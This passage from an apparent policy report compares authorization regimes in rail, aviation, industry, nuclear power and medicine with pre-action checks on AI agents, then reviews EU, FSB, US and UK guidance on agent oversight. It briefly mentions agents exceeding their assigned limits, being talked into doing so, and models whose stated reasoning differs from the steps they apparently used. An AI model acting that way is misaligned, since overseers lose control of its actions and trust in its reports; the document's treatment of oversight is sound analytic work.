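Trains can collide at a junction if the signals let two of them through at once. An interlocking prevents this by linking the signals to each other and to the switches, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signal operator asks for a route by moving a lever or pressing a button. At an automatic interlocking, an approaching train triggers the request.

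The US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 236*, much of which dates from 1968. Before an automatic interlocking can clear a signal, its circuits must confirm three things:

- No train is on the route or on any conflicting route.
- The signals for all conflicting routes show "stop."
- Any waiting period after the cancellation of a conflicting route has ended.

If the route crosses a drawbridge, the bridge must also be locked, with its rails within three-eighths of an inch of the correct position. If any condition fails, the signal stays at "stop".

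The equipment detects trains with a weak current that runs through the rails and holds a relay in place. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops, and the signal returns to "stop." A broken rail or a dead battery normally has the same effect. The regulation calls this the closed circuit principle. When a safety circuit loses power, whatever it controls must go to its most restrictive condition. Software has no such default. If the program that checks an agent's payments crashes, the payment service gets no answer, so its developers must program it in advance to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

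Even this design can show an occupied track as empty, because rust or sand on the rails can keep the wheels from diverting the current. A railroad that knows of such a condition must take other precautions.

An interlocking also keeps the conditions it relied on from changing after it gives permission. Once a signal has cleared an approaching train, nobody can move the switches ahead of it until the signal has returned to "stop" and a set time has passed. Once the train has passed the signal, the switches on its route stay locked. EBL-Core instead cancels a grant when circumstances change. Locking is better for trains because canceling permission does little good if a train can't stop in time. A company could similarly lock a supplier's bank details while a payment to that supplier is pending.

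An AI agent could take over the signal operator's job, and the interlocking would treat its requests as it treats a human operator's. The agent might delay trains or send one to the wrong city, but it couldn't clear two trains onto conflicting routes. The interlocking would prevent that without any information about the agent's reasoning.

The interlocking rules are weaker on record-keeping. Railroads must test mechanical locking at least every two years and record the results, but the rules don't require them to store a reason for each refused route.

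### Positive train control

A red signal doesn't stop a train if the engineer misses it. An interlocking is a good decision point, but for most of railroad history the enforcement point was a person in the cab. Positive train control (PTC) makes a computer on the locomotive an enforcement point. The computer compares the train's position and speed with its limits and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't act in time.

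Under Part 236, a PTC system must prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- entry into a work zone without permission
- movement through a main-line switch that is in the wrong position

Since the end of 2020, positive train control (PTC) has generally governed operations on the main lines where it is required, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). Those lines covered nearly 59,000 route miles in October 2024.

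A dispatcher or the signal system, rather than the computer, authorizes the train to use a section of track, and the computer enforces that authorization. At a work zone, the dispatcher or the worker in charge of the zone decides whether the train may enter, and PTC must keep the train out until that person has given permission.

If a main-line switch's position is unknown, PTC must respond as it would to a switch in the wrong position. Depending on the signals and the danger, it either slows the train to restricted speed or stops it before the switch. Restricted speed is slow enough to stop within half the distance the engineer can see, and never above 20 miles per hour. Citigroup's trading software, by contrast, let a trader dismiss a warning despite the missing data.

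The evidence about a switch must come from a device connected to the switch points or their lock. A command to move the switch isn't enough, because the switch may have jammed. Builders of agent software similarly decide whether to accept an agent's statement that it has completed a step or to check the database.

The regulation also requires cryptographic protection against forgery and alteration for all wireless messages between the office, the trackside equipment and the train. A railroad can't change a safety-critical part of a certified system until the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approves the change, normally within 45 days. Companies that use AI agents often get much less warning when a supplier updates a model.

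An event recorder on the lead locomotive stores the orders and speed limits shown to the engineer, the brake warnings, any automatic braking and whether PTC was working. An investigator can therefore see what the system permitted and when it intervened.

### Drone flights in European U-space

For drones, permission has to cover a path through the air. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) has applied since January 2023 in areas that member states designate as U-space. Drones may fly there only with the support of certain digital services. The regulation exempts some very light drones and flights by authorized model aircraft clubs.

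Before each flight, the drone's operator must send a request to a certified service provider. The request identifies the drone and its operator, and includes its endurance, its emergency procedure if the control link fails, and its planned path in four dimensions, meaning its position at each moment. The provider then checks whether:

- the request is complete and correct
- the path crosses another authorized flight at the same place and time
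- any airspace restriction applies

Suppose one drone has permission to cross a bridge at a height of 60 meters between 10:00 and 10:05, and a second operator asks to cross at the same height at 10:03. Unless the second request has priority, the provider must reject it but may suggest 10:10 instead. Special operations, such as police or rescue flights, have priority, and the provider processes requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

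When the provider accepts a request, it assigns a unique number and sets limits on how far the drone may stray from its path. Once the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorization and may take off only after the provider confirms. EBL-Core similarly separates issuing a grant from redeeming it, but a flight authorization remains in effect during the flight. The provider must keep checking it against new restrictions and crewed aircraft nearby, and must change or withdraw it if necessary.

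The decision process is among the closest legal counterparts to execution governance, but the enforcement is weaker. The operator must wait for confirmation, but the regulation doesn't require the drone to be physically unable to take off without it. Member states decide whether to require a service that alerts the operator and nearby traffic when a drone leaves its path. The regulation also doesn't guarantee independence, because a drone operator can obtain certification and provide the service to itself.

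Providers must keep operational records for at least 30 days, or longer if accident investigators need them. That is long enough to investigate most crashes but may be too short to discover that software has been wrongly refusing certain operators.

### Permits to enter a confined space

A storage tank can kill a worker who climbs in to clean it, because the air may contain too little oxygen or too much flammable gas. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule for such work, 29 CFR 1910.146, requires a permit to enter confined spaces with a serious hazard, such as dangerous air, material that could bury someone or walls that could trap them.

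The crew prepares a written permit that names the space, the purpose, the workers, the hazards and the conditions that make entry acceptable. Someone tests the air for oxygen, flammable gases and toxic gases, in that order. Oxygen below 19.5% or above 23.5% counts as hazardous, as does flammable gas above a tenth of the lowest concentration at which it can ignite. The permit also records the test results, who took each reading and when.

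An entry supervisor then checks that the tests and precautions are complete and signs the permit. Nobody may enter without that signature. The permit lasts no longer than the job, and the supervisor must cancel it if a prohibited condition arises. An attendant stays outside and orders everyone out if something goes wrong.

The entry permit is a detailed permission for one task, with named evidence and an expiry, much like an execution grant on paper. The employer must keep canceled permits for at least a year and use them to review its safety program. The supervisor who authorizes entry may also be one of the workers who enter, if trained for both roles, so someone who wants to finish the job can also authorize it. The rule also allows entry without a full permit in some cases, such as when unsafe air is the only hazard and continuous ventilation is enough to control it.

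An AI agent that schedules maintenance could fill in most of the form, but it couldn't smell a leak the sensors missed or notice that a worker looked unwell. The supervisor's signature is therefore more reliable if they have gone to the tank.

### Consent to changes in a nuclear reactor

In a US nuclear plant, only licensed operators may manipulate the reactor's controls, with limited exceptions for trainees. 10 CFR Part 50 defines the controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying down. For other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, 10 CFR 50.54 has long required the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. For example, a technician testing a valve outside the control room might unintentionally increase the reactor's power by sending it colder water.

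The technician asks the operator, who considers the condition of the plant. If the operator refuses, the technician leaves the valve alone. The operator is independent of the technician but not of the plant's owner, who employs them both. Section 50.54 doesn't prescribe a form for this consent or require a stored reason for each decision, though plants keep control-room logs under other requirements.

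*Part 53* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer US framework for commercial reactors, has a different rule for such equipment. Its section *Facility licensee requirements*, as it stood in July 2026, lets people operate the equipment only while a licensed operator is monitoring the plant, but doesn't require the operator's consent. Without a consent requirement, the operator can respond to an unexpected change but may not get a chance to prevent it.

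The same section allows a machine to refuse some requests. Load following means changing a reactor's output to match the demand for electricity. A plant may do this only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a request that might threaten safe operation. A request from the electricity grid therefore doesn't have to wait for a person to approve it. The section doesn't require the refusing system to be separate from the one that carries out the request, so it is less strict about independence than most vendors of execution governance are.

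An AI agent can't become a licensed nuclear reactor operator because 10 CFR Part 55 requires the license holder to be a person. But reactors have used automatic controls for decades, and it is unclear when a system that chooses its own steps would no longer count as an automatic control.

### Signing a prescription for a controlled drug

US doctors who prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids electronically must follow the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rules in 21 CFR Part 1311. Staff may enter the prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. The doctor reviews a screen showing the patient's name and the drug, strength, quantity and directions, marks the prescription as ready to sign, and then signs using two of these three: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate device.

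The software can't send a valid controlled-drug prescription without this signature. If someone changes the drug or the quantity after the doctor has marked the prescription as ready, the doctor must review it again. The doctor can sign several prescriptions for the same patient at once, as long as they have marked each one as ready. This is similar to dynamic linking for European payments, but the signature also covers the medical details.

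The rule already separates proposing a prescription from authorizing it, so an AI agent could draft prescriptions, as staff members do now, but couldn't lawfully sign them. Doctors must keep sole possession of the separate device and may not share their passwords, so a doctor who gives an agent both breaks the rules even if every prescription is medically sound.

The signature proves who approved the prescription but not whether the patient needs it. The pharmacist has a separate legal responsibility not to fill a prescription that lacks a legitimate medical purpose, and so may catch an agent's draft that the doctor wrongly approved. The signature also does not show that the doctor read the screen carefully, and hospitals have long seen clinicians dismiss warnings.

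The software and the pharmacy must keep their records for two years. The doctor receives a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name, which may reveal the use of a stolen credential that the check missed.

### Safety systems that watch the process

Chemical plants and refineries rely on safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves and automatically bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. The international standard IEC 61511 describes how to design and maintain these systems. Regulators commonly treat it as good practice, though it isn't itself a law.

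Suppose a plant's main controller should close the inlet valve on a gasoline tank when the tank is 90% full. If it doesn't, the safety system closes a second valve at 95%. The safety system responds only to the level in the tank, whether an operator, an AI agent or a broken controller kept the gasoline flowing. It doesn't authorize actions, so an agent could open the inlet valve for a bad reason and the safety system would do nothing until the level reached 95%.

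Unlike action checks, this method doesn't require anyone to predict which sequence of commands might overfill the tank, since every such sequence leads to the same high level. It works only when the danger builds up to a measurable limit with enough time left to act, which doesn't happen with a payment to a thief.

Start-up permissives are closer to pre-action authorization. When an operator presses the button to light a gas boiler, the system allows ignition only if the fuel valves are closed, a fan has cleared any leftover gas from the furnace and the fuel pressure is normal. It permits or refuses a single proposed action, but it doesn't check who pressed the button or whether the plant needs more steam.

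### How often may a safety system fail?

IEC 61511 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which depends largely on how likely the function is to fail when the plant needs it. These are the bands for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
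| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

For a simple device with hidden failures, engineers can estimate the probability as

PFD ≈ λT / 2,

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The division by two reflects the fact that, on average, a hidden failure happens halfway between tests.

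Suppose the tank's safety function fails this way once in 100 years, and staff test it every year. Then

PFD ≈ 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005,

which is in the SIL 2 band. If the main controller would overfill the tank once in ten years, the expected rate of overflows is

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year,

or one in 2,000 years. With a test only every four years, the probability of failure rises to 0.02, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 500 years.

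The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the safety system fail independently. Suppose they share a level sensor, and that sensor causes half of the controller's failures. In those cases the safety system gets the same wrong reading and does nothing. The overflow rate becomes

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 0.05 per year,

or about one in 20 years. Sharing a single sensor has made the protection a hundred times worse. The standard therefore calls for enough separation between the main controller and the safety system that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

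A safety device can fail even when it is separate from the control system. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a gasoline tank was filling, so the control room didn't see the level rise. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because staff had left off the padlock that held it in its operating position, not knowing that the padlock mattered. The tank overflowed, and the vapor cloud exploded.

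The same arithmetic can be used to judge how reliable a check on AI agents would have to be. In the earlier example, a policy that describes 90% of forbidden actions and covers 95% of the paths lets 14.5% of violations through, which is worse than the lowest integrity level allows. The comparison is loose, because the levels were developed for equipment, and a missing rule lets the same violation through every time rather than at random. Testing once a year also helps little if the agent, or an attacker, looks for the gap.

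An agent that can edit the supplier records its check relies on creates the same problem as a shared sensor.

### How the regimes answer the five questions

| Regime | Before the effect? | Individual action? | Independent of the proposer? | Refuses by default? | Leaves a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | Yes | Yes, each route | Yes | Yes | Mainly of tests |
| Positive train control | Yes | Yes, each movement | Yes, of the engineer | Mostly, but trains may continue after a failure | Yes, on the locomotive |
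| U-space authorization | Yes | Yes, each flight | Usually, but an operator can be its own provider | In law, not physically | Yes, for at least 30 days |
| Confined-space permit | Yes | Yes, each entry job | Not always | In law, not physically | Yes, for at least a year |
| Reactor operator's consent (10 CFR 50.54) | Yes | Yes | Yes, when someone else proposes the action | In law, not physically | No set form |
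| Controlled-drug signature | Yes | Yes, each prescription | Only if someone else drafts it; the pharmacist checks separately | Yes, in the software | Yes, for two years |
| Safety instrumented system | Before the accident, but often after the action | No, except start-up permissives | Yes, of the main controller | Moves to a preset safe state | Mainly of tests and shutdowns |

Few of these regimes both enforce a refusal and fully record the reason for it. Railway interlocking enforces refusals most strongly but keeps one of the weakest records. Confined-space permits provide excellent evidence, but a paper permit can't physically stop anyone from entering. Positive train control (PTC) comes closest to doing both, at least while it is working.

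The table also shows that when one person must authorize an action, someone else can usually still carry it out without permission. Employers and regulators rely on training, discipline and penalties to prevent this. These measures don't work on software, so a company that lets an agent propose such actions needs a technical barrier where a signature used to be enough.

### When refusal is dangerous

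The fourth question assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is usually true for a train waiting at a red signal, but not for a nuclear reactor that has just shut down, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. A control that blocks a cooling pump from starting because it can't verify the request could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Some chemical reactions also produce heat, so stopping the cooling water or the stirrer can make them run out of control.

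Sprung objected to universal refusal because of what it costs a bank's customers. In a physical process, the same rule can injure people.

Part 236 deals with this for trains whose PTC fails on the way. It doesn't require the train to stop where it is, which could strand passengers and block the line. The train may continue at a lower speed, depending on what other protection remains:

| Other protection on the line | Maximum speed after PTC fails |
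|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph, or 30 mph with cargo that is poisonous to inhale |
| Block signals, which guard successive sections of track | 59 mph for passenger trains, 49 mph for most freight, 40 mph with poisonous cargo |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph |

If PTC is the only way to deliver orders to the train, the train must run at restricted speed until the railroad has reserved the track ahead. If the faulty equipment is on the train, the train may go no farther than the next designated repair location.

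When the check on an agent's actions fails, a company could similarly reduce the agent's authority, so that some work continues without the failure being treated as permission. The agent might still read documents and draft payments, and perhaps pay small amounts to verified suppliers from a separate account with a low balance, but it could no longer pay anyone new.

Fallbacks also carry risks. The FRA wrote in its 2024 proposal that existing rules didn't adequately cover temporary outages, including when PTC fails to start or a railroad disables it for repairs. In December 2025, two Florida railroads asked to change their certified systems so they could keep running trains during a temporary outage, according to the FRA's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*. The FRA's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent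 accidents in which trains failed to run at restricted speed, and particularly emphasizes PTC's Restricted Mode.

Part 236 treats PTC as protecting against collisions at restricted speed if it enforces the limit of 15 or 20 miles per hour, but the engineer still has to see the train ahead and stop in time. People who serve as a fallback need practice, which becomes harder to get as the automatic system fails less often.

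Another kind of exception covers emergencies. Part 53 lets a nuclear plant depart from its license conditions when public safety requires immediate action and no permitted action would obviously protect people as well. A senior or similarly qualified operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The operator has to judge whether following the license conditions would be more dangerous than departing from them.

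Doctors have a comparable exception for strong painkillers. In an emergency, they can prescribe a limited quantity by phoning a pharmacy, but they must send a proper prescription within seven days. The patient doesn't have to wait for a broken signing device to be fixed, and the pharmacy still gets a record.

Some actions should hardly ever need permission. Under Part 236, automatic train control equipment can stop a train from going too fast, but it must not interfere with the engineer's use of the brakes. The rules on drones differ in that a provider can withdraw an authorization while the drone is in the air. Cutting the power would drop the drone on whatever is below, so operators must have contingency procedures in advance and share them with the provider.

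For an AI agent, this means approving a way to stop an action together with the action. Suppose an agent at a fuel depot has permission to open a tank's inlet valve, and the action check loses its connection while the tank is filling. If the check fails closed on every command, it will refuse the agent's request to close the valve. The safety system should still stop the flow when the tank is 95% full, but the design has lost a layer of protection for no reason. A better grant would cover both opening and closing the valve, and the permission to close it would remain valid if the connection failed.

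Engineers have to decide the safe response for each piece of equipment and each stage of the process, including what to do when they can't tell which stage the process is in. A rule that agents may always close valves would be too simple, because closing the valve on a cooling line could be the most dangerous command in the plant. Part 236 defines a safe state as one in which a system's failure can't cause injury or damage. That state is easy to find for a stationary train, but a drone over a city or a reactor full of hot chemicals may have no completely safe state, only a less dangerous one.

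## What do regulators now expect of AI agents?

The rules on trades, payments and dangerous work apply to an AI agent only because they apply to anyone who does the same thing. More recently, regulators have begun to write about AI itself, and in some texts about agents specifically. The European Union's AI Act is binding, while the texts from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the US banking agencies and Singapore are guidance. A firm can depart from guidance without breaking the law, though it may have to explain why to its supervisor.

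Most of these texts call for human oversight, which is easy to confuse with authorization. Oversight requires that someone be able to follow what an agent does and intervene, while authorization requires that a person or system approve an action before it takes effect. Suppose an agent sends €48,000 to a thief while a trained employee with a stop button is on the phone. The company may well have met a duty to oversee the agent, but it would have failed a duty to block unapproved actions.

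### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan would normally be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the €48,000 payment.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build some measures into the system and leave others to the organization that uses it.

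The people in charge need to understand the system's output and stay aware that they may trust it too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar means, according to the copy of the Act at activeMind.legal.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in an agent's actions, but it doesn't require them to approve those actions beforehand. If a lending agent refuses 400 applicants in one morning, a loan officer must be able to reverse any of the refusals, but Article 14 doesn't require the officer to approve each one before the applicant receives it.

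The requirement that oversight be effective can also be read more strictly. Nobody can effectively oversee an irreversible action that is over in a second unless something holds it first, so the developer of a very fast agent might have to build in a hold for some of its actions. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the general word "effective", and it is weaker for decisions that can still be changed, such as a lender's refusal of a loan.

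### Two people for one biometric match

Paragraph 5 of the same article is much closer to a duty to block. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

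Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for banned fans, and the software matches a visitor's face to a banned fan's. The guards may not turn the visitor away because of the match until two trained people have each confirmed it, so if only one of them is on duty, the guards let the visitor in.

An execution grant covers the action itself, but paragraph 5 only requires the two people to confirm who the visitor is, not to decide what should happen next. They could correctly identify a fan whose ban expired last year, and nothing in the paragraph would stop the guards from turning him away.

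The check also need not be fully independent. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the two people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the person operating the system (copy at Mishcon de Reya). It adds that automatically recording their separate verifications in the system's logs may be enough.

*Article 14*, as reproduced on euaiact.com, lifts the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception covers some of the situations in which a wrong match does the most harm, such as an arrest. The requirement also doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so two people don't have to check the match when a customer approves a payment with a fingerprint.

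None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include lending and remote biometric identification. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products covered by EU safety legislation.

### What the Financial Stability Board proposed in June

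The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but its decisions are not binding. On June 10, 2026, it published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The FSB (2026) stated in its announcement that the practices are not an international standard or a prescriptive approach, but it "strongly encourages" boards and senior managers to refer to them.

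That encouragement may carry more weight than the practices' legal status suggests. A vice chair of the US Federal Reserve leads the committee responsible for the report, and a deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank led the work on AI. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors treat banks that operate in several countries.

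The FSB's consultation report describes agents as a distinct problem for human oversight, because people can't realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, and its actions may be difficult or impossible to undo.

Suppose a bank runs 200 agents, each agent takes 300 steps a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to review a step. Reviewing all 60,000 steps would take 500 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 60 people. If only one step in a hundred needed review, it would take five hours a day.

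Vendors of execution governance start from much the same problem and conclude that software should check each action against fixed rules. The FSB's draft instead suggests that monitoring may require another AI agent or some other form of AI, with people responding to its alerts.

The draft lists six common forms of human oversight. They differ greatly in whether they can stop a particular action:

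| Form of oversight | What people do | Can it stop an action before the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI monitoring | Only if the alert comes in time |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary, such as when the AI's confidence is low | Only if the system holds the case for a person |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | Not directly, though a guardrail might |
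| Kill switch | Shut the AI down or reduce what it can do | Only actions that haven't yet taken effect |
| Contestability | Hear appeals, such as from a customer refused a loan | No |

The FSB considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example. For highly autonomous AI, such as agents, it describes the human-in-command form of oversight, in which people set the limits but don't approve individual actions. This form doesn't by itself specify whether anything checks an action before it happens.

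Under the draft, a firm can use the kill switch to move an agent gradually from autonomous to human operation instead of shutting it off at once, much as a train whose automatic control has failed may continue at a lower speed.

### Payments in the June draft

The draft is most specific about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It lists three controls:

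- "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value"
- restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment
- audit trails of agents' transactions

The draft lets each firm set the value above which a payment needs approval. This threshold limits the size of an unapproved mistake but does not show whether a payment is one. With a threshold of €50,000, the €48,000 invoice would need no approval, whoever owned the account. Lowering the threshold to €40,000 would make this payment need approval, but a thief who knew the new figure could send two smaller invoices.

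Restricting direct access is stricter because it applies to payments of any amount. An agent without access to the payment system can prepare a payment to account 7731, but a person must send it. This comes close to a separate authorization for every payment, but the protection depends on whether the person checks the payments. A clerk who uploads the agent's payment file each afternoon may execute the payments without checking any of them.

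The draft also doesn't specify who may give the two authorizations. Banks usually use "dual authorization" to mean approval by two people, but a firm could read the phrase as allowing two AI agents to give the approvals.

All three controls appear in a list of "some steps that financial institutions take." The FSB wrote most of the practices this way, as descriptions of what institutions do rather than instructions. It also lets smaller or simpler institutions apply only the practices relevant to them. A bank that lets its agent make large payments on its own would therefore be ignoring the FSB's advice but not breaking an FSB rule.

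An example in the draft's annex is more cautious than the list. A financial institution wants to use an agent for a few operational tasks, but the language model behind it makes its steps somewhat unpredictable. The agent might repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned activities. The institution bars it from all financial transactions until its reviewers have tested it further, including by trying to talk it into exceeding its limits.

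### Boundaries, permissions and records

For other actions, the FSB suggests that firms define what an agent may never do and what needs human approval at a checkpoint, such as a high-risk action or a step outside the agent's original task. A bank could write these limits into the agent's system prompt or put a control in front of the tool that blocks any action that breaks them. Either would fit the draft's wording, but OpenAI's tests of a written confirmation policy showed that an instruction alone doesn't prevent every unauthorized transaction.

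Under the draft's cybersecurity practices, firms give each agent, and any agent working under it, only the permissions its task requires. They may also use "dynamic" access management, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions according to circumstances such as a user's behavior or the security of a device. This brings permissions closer to execution governance, but a permission that lasts ten minutes can still cover many different actions.

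The draft calls for more detail about an agent's conduct than a Faramesh record contains. It suggests that firms document the agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded. Reviewers can use this documentation to spot an agent that reads far more customer records than its task requires.

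The reasoning is the least reliable part of such a record. In another example from the FSB's annex, an insurer asks a language model to explain its steps, but knows of research in which models described one set of steps while apparently using another. A log of the agent's tool calls, kept by separate software, doesn't have this weakness.

The FSB also addresses suppliers that change a model without adequate notice. Some banks in its case studies put notification clauses in their contracts and periodically repeat their assessments. If a supplier discloses too little, a firm may require stricter approval for certain actions or limit the AI to less important work at first. A check on each action helps because its rules stay the same when the model changes.

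### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing comments on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions, and agents' distinct risks and controls. It now considers more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval.

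The final guidance evidently doesn't expect a person to approve every action, since a trigger separates the actions that need approval from those that don't. A firm could rely on the model to recognize a trigger and request approval, or it could have separate software hold the action, but only the second approach would be execution governance.

The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their human resources processes and treat agents as "synthetic employees." It now says firms should recognize that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a bank can't rely on the threat of dismissal to make software follow rules. The comparison with employees still had one sensible use, since banks have long limited what any single employee can do alone and could limit agents in the same way.

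PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a passage on how agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A bank that approved an agent to draft emails may therefore face a different risk once someone connects it to the payments system. Neither PYMNTS nor CNA reports whether the final text kept the June draft's list of payment controls, so a bank should check that text before relying on the draft's wording about dual authorization.

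### What respondents asked for

Anyone could comment on the draft until July 22. The FSB's published list of respondents includes banking and insurance associations from several countries, technology companies and individuals. GOLDAi and 11/11 AI used the consultation to propose their own designs for action-level control, which are not part of the FSB's guidance.

Large financial firms wanted less detail. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks but asked it to keep the final report proportionate, technology-neutral and principles-based. It was particularly concerned that the sound practices and case studies might become prescriptive requirements. Its members have an interest in avoiding requirements they would have to meet, but the concern is legitimate. A payment threshold that suits a large bank could be useless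 for a small insurer, and a mandatory design could lock firms into a control that turns out to work badly.

Andrew Devin, who responded as an individual, saw the opposite problem. He supported the sound practices but argued that neither they nor existing rules in the US, Australia and elsewhere specify what evidence a firm needs for a particular decision. Without that evidence, he said, nobody can verify or reconstruct how a firm relied on AI in an important decision. He is asking for better decision records, which a firm could keep without blocking any actions. Such records would have helped the lender in Han's example, who had to explain a refusal after the supplier had updated the model.

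The FSB cited feedback as one reason for strengthening its text on agents, but that isn't evidence that it adopted any vendor's design. Risk-based triggers for human approval were a common idea before the consultation. For example, Singapore's framework recommended approval at significant checkpoints.

### The gap in the American guidance

On April 17, 2026, US banking agencies revised their long-standing guidance on model risk, which is the chance of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. This leaves an obvious gap, since a bank might look to this guidance first for rules on agents.

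Despite the exclusion, banks' wider risk-management duties still apply to their agents, as do the laws on particular activities. A bank that uses an agent in lending must still explain a refusal to the applicant. The credit-scoring model that the agent uses may also remain within the guidance, even though the agent doesn't. The bank would then have validated the score carefully under the guidance, but would have to work out from general principles how to control the agent that acts on it.

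Even if the guidance on model risk had included agents, it wouldn't have created a duty to authorize each of their actions, because such guidance is mostly about developing, testing and monitoring models. The agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, which would collect evidence and opinions from the public but wouldn't by itself impose any duties.

The *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, published in February 2026, adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI risk framework to financial firms. A bank can use it to find and organize the controls it needs, which may include an authorization check. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require that check.

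### Value or reversibility?

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority published good practice for firms on October 19, 2026. Good practice illustrates how firms can meet their existing duties without adding new rules, so the hard limits on a British firm that trades through an agent still come from the trading rules.

IMDA's framework for agents in Singapore is also guidance. The FSB's draft bases payment approval on value, while approval under IMDA's framework also depends on whether an action is high-stakes or irreversible.

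The difference is easiest to see by applying both approaches to the same actions:

| Proposed action | Needs approval with a €50,000 payment threshold? | Needs approval if irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €48,000 by instant transfer to a new account | No | Yes |
| Move €60,000 between two accounts the company owns | Yes | No, the company can move it back |
| Email a confidential merger file to an outsider | Not covered | Yes |
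| Add a note to a supplier's record | Not covered | No |

Reversibility is the better criterion in each of these cases. It is harder to apply, because software can read the amount from a payment instruction, but the instruction may not show whether the recipient would return the money. Many ordinary payments are also irreversible in practice, so a company that took the criterion literally could end up asking staff to approve nearly all of them. A sensible rule would combine the two, requiring approval for any payment above the threshold and for smaller payments to unverified accounts.

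### Is a separate authorization required for every action?

None of these texts requires a separate authorization for every action an agent takes. Here is how the most specific ones answer the five comparison questions:

| Question | AI Act, general oversight | AI Act, biometric matches | FSB's June draft, payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, where a firm adopts the control |
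| Individual action? | No | Yes, each identification that someone wants to act on | Payments above a chosen value, or all of them if a person must execute each one |
| Independent of the proposer? | People oversee the system | Two people, one of whom may operate the system | Usually, but the draft doesn't define dual authorization |
| Refuses by default? | No | In law, with exceptions | Where approval is required |
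| Leaves a record? | Yes, under separate rules on logging | Yes, under the same rules | Yes, an audit trail |

In the table, only the two-person rule for biometric matches imposes a binding duty to hold back an action, and it covers one narrow use of AI. The FSB's payment controls could cover far more actions, but firms can choose whether and how to apply them.

The strongest duties to block an AI agent's action still come from rules that don't mention agents. A US broker must reject an agent's order if it would exceed the customer's credit threshold. A European bank must refuse a payment whose amount changed after the customer approved it. Both duties apply whether or not the firm classifies its software as high-risk or follows the FSB's guidance.

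An action check would help a bank meet these expectations, because it can enforce a payment threshold or hold an irreversible step for a person to review. Regulators don't currently require such a check for everything an agent does. To follow the guidance, a bank would still need people who can understand the agent, stop it and answer customers' appeals, even if software had approved each action.

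## When does human approval make an action safer?

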